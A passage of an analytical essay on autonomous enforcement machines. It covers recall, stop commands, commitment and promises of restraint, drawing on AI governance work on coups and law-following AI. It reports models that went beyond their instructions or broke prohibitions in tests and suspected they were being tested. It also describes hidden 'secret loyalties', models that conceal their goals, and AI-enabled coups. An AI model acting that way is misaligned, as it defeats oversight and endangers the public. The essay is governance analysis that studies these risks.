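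Testing might not reveal such faults before deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's original evaluation. At that rate, a tester who tried five runs would have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in the simulations, but they also more often suspected that someone was testing whether they behaved as their developers intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

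All these experiments used cybersecurity tasks with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so they do not measure how often an armed machine would misbehave. But they show that asking a model to evaluate an action is a poor way to predict whether the model will take it.

Unpredictability also weakens the threat. People can obey a rule only if they know what it forbids. If nobody can tell how a learned system will classify a vigil or a bread queue, staying away from protests may not seem much safer than joining them. A ruler could set written limits on the learned system, such as where it may fire and how many shots. These would cap the damage from a misjudgement, but people in the areas where it may fire would still have to guess what it would treat as a protest.

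### The people who write and test the code

Rulers have always depended on the people who use force for them. Even with AI surveillance, an autocrat's henchmen "can shirk, defect, or disobey", according to the Journal of Democracy's introduction to an October 2026 article by Lian. Armed machines would shift some of that dependence to programmers and testers.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A ruler has formal authority over the program, but few rulers can read code. If the limit is 500 people, an engineer who chooses how to count those half-hidden behind a statue may change the total from 480 to 520, and so decide whether the machine will fire, without the ruler ever hearing about it.

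Omissions in the programming can also have large consequences. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which a government rushes to buy military robots and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders from the head of state, so a rushed procurement has decided when the head of state can override the law.

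Programmers could also betray the ruler. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve its official purpose but covertly serves someone else. Autonomous military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup. The head of an AI company could have its systems build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on in turn. Researchers have already built small demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A ruler who can recall his machines may be able to stop them once the betrayal becomes apparent, but a ruler who cannot is protected only by testing before deployment.

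Forethought recommends that independent groups audit military AI and that governments buy it from several suppliers. A ruler could do both, but every auditor would learn what the machine fails to detect. That information would be valuable to an opposition, and an auditor could sell it without altering the code. Using fewer auditors would make a leak less likely but leave the ruler more dependent on each of them.

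A ruler who buys a trained model from a company may never control its most basic instructions. OpenAI, for example, writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. A government that built an enforcer on such a model would be in the position of a developer. The company might have trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, and the government might discover this only in a crisis.

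Soldiers can refuse orders at any time, including when the ruler most needs them, whereas programmers have most of their power just before deployment, when they can still delay the work or demand something in return for it. Once the machines are deployed and nobody can change them, the ruler has less to fear from the programmers' future disloyalty, though he still has to live with anything they did earlier.

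### Binding successors

An enforcer that outlasts the ruler who programmed it will keep applying his rules under his successor. Legislators also bind their successors, but a later parliament can repeal an ordinary law and usually amend a constitution, while a ruler who inherits an enforcer he cannot recall has no way to repeal its program.

Erich Honecker lost power in East Germany on 18 October 1989, and three weeks later his successors opened the border. If Honecker had guarded the border with machines nobody could recall, the machines would have fired on the crowds that the new leaders were letting through.

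A successor who wants reform could announce a free election without waiting for a protest, and the machine would not stop the announcement. But parties usually hold rallies before an election, and a rally in the main square would draw more than 500 people. The successor would have to keep the campaign out of the square or warn voters that they could be killed for attending a rally there.

The old ruler may want this if he fears that his heirs will be too soft, because the machine binds them as well as him. Forethought raises a more extreme possibility, that leaders who seized power in a coup could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Those systems could presumably adapt to new conditions, whereas a fixed program would keep following the old ruler's instructions even where they no longer served his goals.

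The ruler also has an incentive to choose a more aggressive setting than he would if he had to live with all the machine's mistakes. If he expects to rule for five years and the machine will last for 20, about three quarters of its false alarms will happen under his successors, while he gets the full benefit of a quiet capital during his own rule.

Some successors will welcome the machine because they inherit a deterrent without the blame for building it. But it would also protect a successor who was the old ruler's enemy, such as a general who seizes the palace. A machine programmed to attack crowds in the square would fire on people demanding the old ruler's return. The old ruler could have programmed it to spare his own supporters, but then the general's opponents could avoid attack by carrying the old ruler's portrait.

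## How much recall a ruler can keep

A ruler would have less to fear from mistakes in the program if he kept some power to correct the machine after deployment. In the challenge game, any chance of repression above one in four deters the opposition, so the ruler can keep a stop command as long as it fails often enough to keep the chance above that threshold.

### A stop command that sometimes fails

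Suppose the machine attacks every protest unless the ruler stops it, and his stop command works with probability r. He would rather concede than repress, so he always sends the command. The chance of repression is then 1 − r, which exceeds 0.25 when r is below 0.75.

At r = 0.74, a protest that goes ahead anyway is worth 0.74 × 4 + 0.26 × 1 = 3.22 to the ruler, instead of the 1 he gets without recall. That is 6.78 less than he gets in a quiet month, compared with 9 less without recall. If c is the share of months with a crisis when he has full recall, and d is the share in which the machine attacks, a ruler without recall is better off with the machine only if d is below about 0.67c. At r = 0.74, this limit rises to 6c/6.78, or about 0.88c, if d counts every attack the machine starts, including those he stops.

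Partial recall helps even more with false alarms. If the command works, the ruler still gets 10 because there is no protest to concede to. His average payoff from a false alarm is therefore 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 1 = 7.66, so he loses 2.34 on average instead of the 9 he would lose without recall. The ruler who would otherwise face 12 protests in 100 months, and whose machine deters all but two, could tolerate 24 false alarms in that time with this unreliable command, compared with five without recall.

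But r = 0.74 leaves almost no margin, because a protest is then worth 5 × 0.74 − 15 × 0.26 = −0.2 to the opposition, barely worse than staying at home. In the food shortage, the threshold was 0.5, so r would have to be below that.

Imperfect sensors also reduce how much recall a ruler can keep. If the machine recognises only 70 per cent of protests, r has to be below about 0.64. If it waits for strong evidence and recognises only 30 per cent, r has to be below about 0.17. A ruler therefore probably can't have a cautious machine that he can also usually stop.

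### Why people would doubt the odds

As with a hidden override, the ruler has a strong incentive to secretly make the stop command reliable. At r = 0.74, doing so would reduce his loss by 2.34 on every false alarm, so organisers will expect him to have done it.

Let p be the probability they assign to his having left the command as unreliable as he says. They then put the chance of repression at p(1 − r), which has to exceed 0.25. If he claims to have no stop command, they have to be more than 25 per cent sure that he is telling the truth. If he claims one that works half the time, they have to be more than 50 per cent sure, and at r = 0.74 more than 96 per cent sure.

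His claim is also harder to check than a claim that the machine has no radio receiver. A machine whose stop command works 74 per cent of the time has a receiver, and a small software change could make the command work every time.

The ruler might avoid this problem by drawing lots in public, once a protest has begun, to decide whether his command to stop the machine takes effect. Drawing them beforehand would be useless, because people would march whenever they knew he could stop it.

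Economists have used a number like r to study central banks. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) describes "quasi commitment", in which a bank announces a plan and abandons it with a fixed probability. *Imperfect Credibility versus No Credibility of Optimal Monetary Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2021) uses the same framework and finds that most of the large gains from commitment appear even when the bank is almost certain to abandon its plan.

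A ruler needs more credibility than that, because the opposition in the challenge game makes one yes-or-no decision, and a small chance of repression doesn't change that decision. These models also treat a broken promise as an accident. *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Models* (2016) acknowledges that this is a simplification, since policymakers decide when to revise their plans. Likewise, even if a ruler's stop command fails by accident, he decides whether to repair it.

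### Commitment and flexibility in economic theory

A random failure is a crude way to limit recall, because it treats every situation alike. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which choices people should take away from their future selves. Their main example is a saver who expects to be tempted to overspend but may also have a good reason to spend, such as an illness, that nobody else can verify. The saver should keep every option if there is no temptation, and fix the whole plan in advance if no new information can arrive.

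When a saver faces both uncertain needs and temptation, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose real needs range from 1 to 2 and temptation makes each feel a quarter larger. A saver with a need of 1.5 will spend as if it were 1.875, which is still within the range of real needs, but a saver with a need of 1.8 will spend as if it were 2.25, which is more than any real need could justify. Near the top of the range, freedom only produces overspending, so the plan should remove the largest spending options.

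A minimum savings requirement may be enough for the saver, depending on how likely the different needs are. If it is enough, the saver can choose any amount above the minimum. The stronger the temptation to spend, the higher the minimum should be. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that likes spending more than its citizens do, and conclude that a constitution should cap its spending.

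A ruler is tempted to yield, so the equivalent rule would limit how far he can yield. For example, he could have a machine that always uses at least tear gas on a protest, while he decides during the crisis whether it uses anything worse. If tear gas is worth −5 to the opposition, people stay at home, and if the machine mistakes a funeral for a protest, it need not kill anyone. But he would also have to rule out an early election afterwards, or protesters might put up with the tear gas to get one.

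Unlike the saver, the ruler has opponents. Protesters can increase his temptation to yield, for instance by bringing a larger crowd, so he would need a tighter limit than his own weakness alone would require.

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the person writing the rule knows how likely each situation is. In *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a company's headquarters sets limits for a local manager who knows the market but always wants to invest too much. Headquarters doesn't know which market conditions are likely, so it minimises the largest loss it could suffer. If it must choose one fixed set of permitted investments, it can do no better than to give the manager either complete freedom or none.

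It can do better by choosing the limits at random. In one example, either extreme risks a loss of 1/4. Allowing a single low investment one time in three, and a range of higher ones otherwise, reduces the largest expected loss to 3/16. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) finds that a headquarters that knows only the average conditions also gets a better guarantee from a cap drawn at random than from any fixed one.

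The best rule that He and colleagues found always allows one low default investment, forbids anything slightly higher, and sometimes allows a range of much larger investments. Under such a rule, a ruler could leave the machine alone or call off most of its attack, but nothing in between. If he wanted to yield only a little, the smallest permitted step would be too large, so he would leave the machine alone. This counts against the tear-gas design, which lets him make small adjustments.

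These results give some support to a random stop command for a ruler who cannot predict his crises. But the manager in these models knows which limits apply before acting, and nobody else tries to exploit those limits. A ruler would have to keep protesters from learning the result of the draw before they marched.

### Four ways to limit recall

The ruler can also limit recall by restricting when, how or with whom he may use it. The table applies where he cannot secretly get round the restriction.

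| Design | During a protest | What the ruler can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order takes effect a day later | Too slow to help | A long campaign or a failed policy |
| Stop order has a heavy cost | Not worth using | A false alarm |
| Stop order needs others' consent | Depends on who they are | Whatever they agree is a mistake |
| Machine switches off unless renewed | No help until the term ends | A policy that has outlived its purpose |

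A recall order that took effect after a day's *delay* would have let the Americans in Leys's submarine scenario honour the ceasefire, provided the order could reach the submersibles. It would not save a crowd that set off a police machine by mistake. Organisers might use the delay by announcing a march a week ahead, giving the ruler time to stop the machine. But if he does nothing, they still get −15 by marching, so he can ignore the announcement unless they have committed themselves to march.

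A heavy penalty for stopping the machine can lead a ruler to stop it during false alarms but not during real protests, as long as he can tell which he is facing. Suppose stopping it lowers his payoff by 4. If he stops it during a protest and concedes, he gets 4 − 4 = 0, which is less than the 1 he gets from repression, so he lets it attack. If he stops it during a false alarm, he gets 10 − 4 = 6 instead of 1, so he stops it. Any penalty between 3 and 9 leads to the same choices. The opposition still faces certain repression if it protests, and the ruler can tolerate 13 false alarms in 100 months instead of five.

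Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, analysed a device like this for central banks in 1992. A government appoints a banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but keeps the right to override the banker if it accepts some political damage. Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that in extreme circumstances the banker gives way, just far enough that an override isn't worth the damage. The government gets some flexibility without ever having to use the override. A machine that follows its program will not give way like this, so a ruler who wants flexibility has to override it and accept the damage each time.

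Somebody also has to penalize the ruler for breaking a commitment. Lohmann argues that political penalties come from audiences who can punish a broken commitment, such as voters, and that a "tinpot dictatorship" lacks them and has to rely on physical force. A dictator could perhaps also use a physical penalty, such as a stop command that burns out the machine. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed that deliberate waste can be part of the best commitment, correcting Amador and colleagues' conclusion that a saver with only two possible levels of need could always do without it.

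Even the right penalty for recall may not prevent a bad outcome. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Those wages cause unemployment at the existing exchange rate, which can make devaluing worth the penalty. In one of his examples, the same penalty can lead to either a 13.5 or a 44.6 per cent chance of devaluation. The second outcome is worse than having a rate that nobody can change.

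A crowd could have the same effect. Suppose repression is worth 1 to the ruler if 10,000 people come and −10 if 100,000 come, while stopping the machine is worth −4. He would let it attack the smaller crowd but stop it from attacking the larger one. If people expect him to stop it, 100,000 may come, and he will then do as they expected. Few will come if they expect an attack. If the machine has no stop command, people can't count on him to stop it, but a large crowd that came anyway could be massacred.

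Requiring *consent* lets people other than the ruler judge the facts. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how this works under world trade rules. A government may set any tariff below an agreed cap, but it has to verify that circumstances justify a higher one. Similarly, a ruler could need a court to confirm that there is no protest before he stops the machine. The court would have to decide within minutes, much faster than ordinary trade disputes are resolved.

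The choice of people matters more than their number. If two officials must both agree, and each would do so 80 per cent of the time independently, the stop command works 64 per cent of the time, which is low enough for deterrence. But both officials will be looking at the same crowd and may be equally horrified, which would make them more likely to agree. A ruler who appoints people who always agree with him has full recall, while hardliners may refuse to stop even a response to a false alarm. In West Germany, state governments could obstruct changes to the central bank, but Lohmann notes that the national government largely got its way after delays and political damage. A dictator could arrest the people who refused.

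The machine also has to recognise a valid release. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested AI agents holding a promise that only its beneficiary could cancel. Some agents dropped the promise when the wrong person told them to, and others carried it out after the beneficiary had cancelled it. Giving agents a record of whom they owed the promise to made some models more likely to carry out a cancelled promise, because the record still listed it as open. In gpt-6-luna, the rate of this error rose from 21 to 37 per cent. A physical switch with two keys would avoid this problem.

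A machine with an *expiry date* switches itself off unless the ruler renews it. Renewing it is easy while the active machine keeps people at home and the streets quiet. The ruler has to renew it before the term ends, because he would not want to switch it back on once it is off and a crowd has gathered. Organisers may therefore call a strike for the week before renewal.

Expiry is most useful to a ruler's successors, who can end the old policy by not renewing the machines. If machines had guarded the East German border, those that needed weekly renewal could have been off by the time Honecker's successors opened it, but those with a one-year term might still have been running.

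The shorter the machine's permission lasts before it needs renewal, the more recall the ruler keeps. If it lasts an hour, he can end an attack within the hour by not renewing it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for networks of software agents, recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk tasks because an order to revoke a permission may reach a disconnected agent late. Short permissions suit an owner who wants to keep control, but they weaken a threat that depends on losing it. An enemy who can jam the renewal signal could also disarm the machine by waiting for its permission to expire. Perimeter, too, bound Soviet leaders only after they had activated it.

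### Software updates as a form of recall

A ruler who has removed the stop command may still want to send his machines new software, because protesters invent new tricks and engineers discover faults. But if he can update the software, he can install a version that never fires. He can also disable the machines less openly, by raising the size of gathering they attack from more than 500 people to more than 500,000, or by sending a new map that puts the main square outside their area.

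A ruler could try to allow only updates that leave the threat intact. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* applies a similar kind of rule to delegated authority, under which an agent can never have wider permissions, a larger budget or a longer term than the agent that delegated to it. If an enforcer accepted only updates that narrowed its powers, the ruler could still recall it step by step.

If an autonomous enforcer accepted only updates that widened its powers, its ruler could not use updates to weaken the threat. But he could not fix false alarms either, because that requires telling the machine not to fire at something it now fires at. An update that improved its vision might make it attack some new crowds and spare others, and with a learned system nobody could be sure in advance which ones.

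The ruler could put the same restrictions on updates as on a stop command, such as a 30-day wait or a court's approval. But with a 30-day wait, a machine that mistakes fireworks for gunfire would stay dangerous for a month after engineers found the fault. If a court had to approve each update, the judges would need experts who could tell a repair from a disguised recall.

A ruler who completely closes the channel for recalling or updating a machine makes its threat easier to believe, but also makes every fault permanent. If New Year fireworks set off a machine that lasts for 20 years, it could attack 20 New Year crowds, whereas an update after the first attack might prevent the rest.

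Even a machine that accepts no new software needs power and ammunition. If it has to return to a depot every three days, the ruler can keep it there, and protesters can learn how long they would have to wait for it to leave. Solar panels and a larger magazine would let it stay out longer, but the ruler would also have to wait longer to correct a mistake.

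## Machines that hold rulers to promises of restraint

A ruler who wants a crowd to leave the square can offer an amnesty, but once the square is empty he would rather arrest the organisers than keep his promise. He would lose that choice if enforcement were left to a machine that he could not order to arrest them.

Suppose a ruler offers the organisers of an occupation an amnesty if they go home. Honouring it is worth 7 to him and 1 to them, breaking it is worth 9 to him and −10 to them, and a continued occupation is worth 4 to him and 0 to them. If his police obey every order, he would break his word, so the organisers stay and he gets 4. If his police are machines that refuse to arrest anyone the amnesty covers, and he cannot override them, the organisers go home and he gets 7.

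The ruler gains 3 by losing an option, just as he gained 6 in the challenge game by losing the power to call off an attack. The machine must be one that he cannot stop if it backs a threat, or cannot start if it backs a promise of restraint, even when he most wants to.

People have to be much surer of a promise than of a threat before they act on it. Let x be the chance that the ruler has kept a secret override. Going home is worth (1 − x) − 10x to the organisers, which is positive only if x is below 1/11, so they must be more than about 91 per cent sure that he has no override. In the challenge game, being slightly more than 25 per cent sure was enough to keep them at home. The more harm the ruler can do, the less sure people need to be of a threat for it to deter them, and the surer they need to be of a promise before they rely on it.

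A promise of restraint also has to cover everything the ruler could use to break it, whereas one group of machines in the square is enough to carry out a threat. If the machines refuse to arrest the organisers but he still has a few hundred loyal policemen, he can send the policemen instead.

A promise of restraint is easier on the ruler in one way, because he can keep some control over the machines. He can keep a stop command, since switching a machine off cannot break a promise not to use force. He can also send it new software, provided it accepts only updates that narrow what it may do. This does not work for a promise to protect somebody. If the machines guard parliament, for example, the ruler could begin a coup by switching them off.

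### The autocrat's credibility problem

Rulers had trouble making believable promises long before anyone could build such machines. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs captains to fight for him but can pay them only after he wins. He can then hold power for a while without most of them, so he is tempted to keep the money. If nobody can punish him for keeping it, the captains expect not to be paid and don't fight.

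In Myerson's example, the ruler of an island collects 90 a year, and a challenger appears about once every five years. The ruler has 30 captains, who will each fight for 2.5 a year. Paying them leaves him 15 a year, which is worth 100 to him once Myerson allows for the delay and the risk of defeat. If he stops paying, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360, so he would cheat.

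The remedy is a court where the captains meet, find out whether the leader has cheated any of them, and can depose him at once if he has. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them and they fight for him. A court that could only refuse to help him in the next battle would be too weak, because he would still prefer the 360 he could get by cheating. The leader is better off giving his supporters the power to overthrow him, because on the eve of his first battle his prospects are worth 50 with a strong court and nothing if nobody will support him.

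Myerson's ruler makes his promise to his captains, not to the population, and he keeps it because the captains could remove him. Most subjects have no such power. A machine that would not harm subjects would protect them even without that power, because it would prevent the harm instead of punishing the ruler afterwards.

Armed machines could also destroy the arrangement Myerson describes. A ruler whose machines fight without pay does not need captains, so he has no reason to let them judge him.

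Ordinary institutions often fail to bind a dictator. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, points out that courts and legislatures respond to the interests of whoever appoints them. She suggests that a dictator can make a more credible promise by letting a ruling party control access to government posts. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers. Both remedies depend on people who could take power themselves. A machine need not be a rival for power, but someone must still control the limits on what it does.

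### When the promise is worth buying

A ruler never has to carry out a threat that succeeds, but a promise of restraint restricts him every day, even when he has found a new enemy. He might therefore prefer a machine that nobody can stop from attacking a protest but that he can also send after anyone he chooses.

If the ruler could also use the machine against people who stay home, his threat to protesters would be weaker, because people who might be harmed at home have less reason to stay there. Even a ruler who cares only about deterring protests therefore has some reason to want a guarantee that the machine will leave other people alone.

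How much a ruler would give up depends on what he needs from his subjects. *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson, 2008) considers a ruler tempted to seize what investors build. People may be afraid to invest if nothing checks him. If they are free to speak and organise, a seizure could cause a scandal that drives him from office, so they invest more and he collects more tax. But the same freedom makes him easier to overthrow for other reasons. *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain?* (2008) argues that dictators who depend on domestic investment create legislatures that bind them, while those who live on natural resources use legislatures to bribe and split the opposition without being bound by them.

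A machine that could not be used to seize factories might reassure investors without giving anyone the freedom to organise against the ruler. He would give up less than under the liberalisation Myerson describes, and his subjects would benefit much less. He could also evade the restriction by taxing the factories until they were worthless.

Elected leaders may also want a way to make their promises of restraint credible. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) describes a well-meaning executive who cannot prove good intentions, because an ill-meaning one would make the same statements. Voters then withhold powers they would like to grant. Suppose they would gain 10 by giving emergency powers to a well-meaning president and lose 40 by giving them to a bad one. They will agree only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the president is well-meaning. If the police machines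 reliably refused to arrest political opponents, and this cut the possible loss from 40 to 10, voters would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure.

AI may also give rulers less reason to make such promises. Forethought likens a government that could raise most of its revenue by taxing AI projects to one that relies on oil revenue. A government funded by AI taxes would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, and so less reason to reassure them.

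### Foreclosure guarantees

The most detailed proposals for machine-backed restraint concern promises between states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would let it get its way in everything indefinitely. They think this may be impossible, but rivals might still start a war to prevent it, so the United States would benefit if they believed its promise.

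A government could not make its promise convincing by spending money. In the square, a display costing 11 identified the ruler who valued the square highly, because the other ruler would not pay that much. Here, a government that planned to conquer its rivals would gain more than a peaceful one from being trusted for a few years, so it would pay at least as much. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it exceeds the gain from conquest, and a country powerful enough to conquer its rivals might no longer care about its reputation. Its leaders or their aims may also change.

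Patell and Guest therefore consider *foreclosure guarantees*, actions taken now that would make a later attack very difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities an attack would need, such as designing new kinds of weapons. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even when the operator asks.

The paper acknowledges several difficulties with this guarantee. Nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and Claude Mythos 5 sometimes broke even an explicit prohibition. Rivals would have to check that every powerful American system they knew of had the guarantee and that no others existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. AI doing ordinary scientific research could also produce weapons that work without AI.

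An AI system could also help build a successor without these limits. Its designers could make it refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee, and make each successor do the same. But Patell and Guest warn that this would suppress the ability to modify an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in malicious goals.

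### Active shields

An *active shield*, an idea Patell and Guest take from work by Drexler in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Unlike Kahn's doomsday machine, which had to fire when its country was attacked, a shield lets its owner decide whether to fire back. It therefore assures others that its owner cannot use it to attack first, but leaves the threat of retaliation to human judgement.

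Governments put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use by individuals, but those locks do not stop the government that owns the weapons. Patell and Guest say that shields could bind a government only if rivals could confirm that the weapons really are shields and that nobody has tampered with them or built replacements without the constraint. The shields would also have to make up enough of the arsenal that the government could not use the remaining weapons to do what the constraint prevents.

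The shield also has to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Even when negotiating the trigger, each government would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

A limit on where a weapon works is easier to enforce. A missile would need only its own location to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule that autonomous weapons may not fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human insurrection. Location alone could not enforce that rule, because the rule would still allow the weapons to fight foreign invaders inside the country.

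### Automatic degradation

The third proposal, *automatic degradation*, reverses the doomsday machine. Evidence that a state has struck first would trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys some of that state's own assets. In a simple version, a switch would cut the power to its military data centres.

Patell and Guest see the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partial precedent. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic degradation should allow a similar override. It might let a powerful state escape punishment, but without it a false alarm could lead to disaster.

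The penalty has to be large. If a first strike were worth 100 to a government and the system would detect four strikes in five, the penalty would have to exceed 125 to deter it. But a rival who could forge the evidence could then destroy that much of the government's assets without attacking. Patell and Guest point out that the larger the penalty, the more assurance a government will want that nobody can manipulate the trigger. A government might also build new weapons outside the scheme, although that would cost money and might be noticed.

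They admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept active shields or automatic degradation today. They also doubt that any measure would fully reassure a rival who was sure that America could and would destroy it. Most rivals would be less certain. Suppose losing its independence would be worth −100 to a rival, and starting a war to prevent that would be worth −40. The rival starts the war only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 40 per cent, so measures that reduced its estimate from 50 to 30 per cent would prevent the war. The organisers in the square needed much more certainty because they could refuse the amnesty and lose almost nothing.

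### AI that follows the law

The law can supply the terms of a ruler's promise to subjects. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, particularly those that exercise government power, should stay within the law when serving whoever directs them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principal into trouble.

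Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes and court decisions, follow changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Such a system would still face situations that its instructions don't cover, but it could apply a large body of law to them.

They use a prison example to explain why ordinary legal penalties would not restrain AI henchmen. A warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a legal person. The medical staff acted in good faith, and in some American states he cannot sue the state either. An AI warden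 also does not fear prison.

Human officials can hold rulers to promises of restraint. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models how officials who might be punished after a ruler falls drag their feet over illegal orders. The ruler may then choose a legal policy that they will carry out well, even if he would prefer an illegal one. But each official's choice depends on what the others do, so they may all end up obeying. Machines with the same training would not have this problem, because if one refused an order, the others probably would too.

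The same dependence on people makes coups difficult. Plotters have always needed soldiers to join them or at least stay out of the way, although more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought. If AI systems obeyed one person, a head of state could do without soldiers and civil servants, and strikes would have less effect. He could eventually replace even the people who had helped him seize power. A small group with sole access to the best hacking tools might also take over military machines that were not built to serve any particular person.

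Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. It also recommends that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Each officer could control only a small group of them, or large operations could require several people's approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Even if a machine failed to recognise a coup, the plotter would still need other people's help to command enough machines.

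### Who interprets the law

When the president says an order is legal and a court says it is not, a law-following machine has to choose between them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the machine rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then act on an eccentric interpretation. They find it more appealing for the machine to predict what a court would decide. The machine must ignore the chance that someone will bribe the judge or that the president will issue a pardon, because neither makes an act legal.

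Predicting how courts would rule gives little guidance on rules that courts never get to apply, including many that bind the executive. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute could require government machines to disregard such interpretations. Forethought warns that a skilled plotter, perhaps with AI assistance, could write a legal justification designed to satisfy the machines.

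If the machines follow the courts, a single judge might change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. A panel would make one eccentric or corrupt judge less dangerous, but it would do little where the ruler appoints every judge.

Legal texts also leave choices to the designer. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants asked whether a machine should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and how strictly. Legislators often pass rules that they expect officials to enforce only occasionally, so perfect obedience could make those rules much harsher than intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that an act may be harmless when done by a person but harmful when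 done by a machine at great speed or scale. For example, a police officer may lawfully watch who enters one house, but machines that watched every house in the country might not break any rule written for officers.

### When the ruler changes the law first

A machine that follows current law binds a ruler only to the extent that someone else controls the law. If the ruler controls parliament, he can pass a law that bans gatherings in the square and allows the police to shoot, and the machine will shoot the next day. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a legitimate guide for machines because citizens enact it democratically, but that argument gives no reason to trust machines that follow a dictator's decrees.

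The designers could have the machine follow the law as it stood on the day of deployment. A ruler's later decrees would then have no effect, but neither would reasonable laws passed by a later, freely elected parliament. A compromise would fix a few basic limits, such as not firing on unarmed people, and let the machine follow current law on everything else. Changing those limits could require the same consent as amending the constitution, and a delay of several months to give people time to resist or leave.

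A rule against undermining the constitution would be useful because some steps towards a coup are legal. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests this rule as a minimum requirement, but says it would be hard to tell when a system had broken it. Existing limits are much easier to remove. The same article notes that only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time.

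Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A government cannot change a contract with an AI company by itself, and other powerful people may resist changes that weaken them. Many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Even powerful people have an interest in preventing that opportunity while no one knows who will have it. These are good reasons where companies, courts and parties can still refuse a ruler, but they are much weaker where he already controls those institutions, which is where his subjects most need a promise of restraint.

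### When refusal is dangerous

A machine that refuses its government's orders can also be wrong. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakenly declines to attack a lawful target and leaves allied troops exposed. If each of 1,000 human officers has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a lawful order for an unlawful one, and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten will refuse it. If 1,000 machines run the same model, they could all make the same mistake and refuse the order.

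Using several models from different companies would make this less likely, but it would also give a ruler more chances to find one that will carry out an illegal order. If each of five models independently had a 10 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that at least one would obey would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent.

A machine that only refuses to arrest the judges leaves the government free to argue, go to court or send somebody else. If it also arrests the president for giving the order, it has taken power, even if its legal reasoning is sound. O'Keefe and colleagues ask only for refusal. Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on what the system has learned, so that people can shut them down if they attempt a coup.

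A government could also protect itself against mistaken refusals by keeping enough human soldiers and police to act when the machines will not. But the more it keeps, the more force a ruler can use without the machines restraining him. He would still have to persuade these people to carry out an order the machines had refused, and they might refuse it too. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several military commanders did not carry out their orders. Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse.
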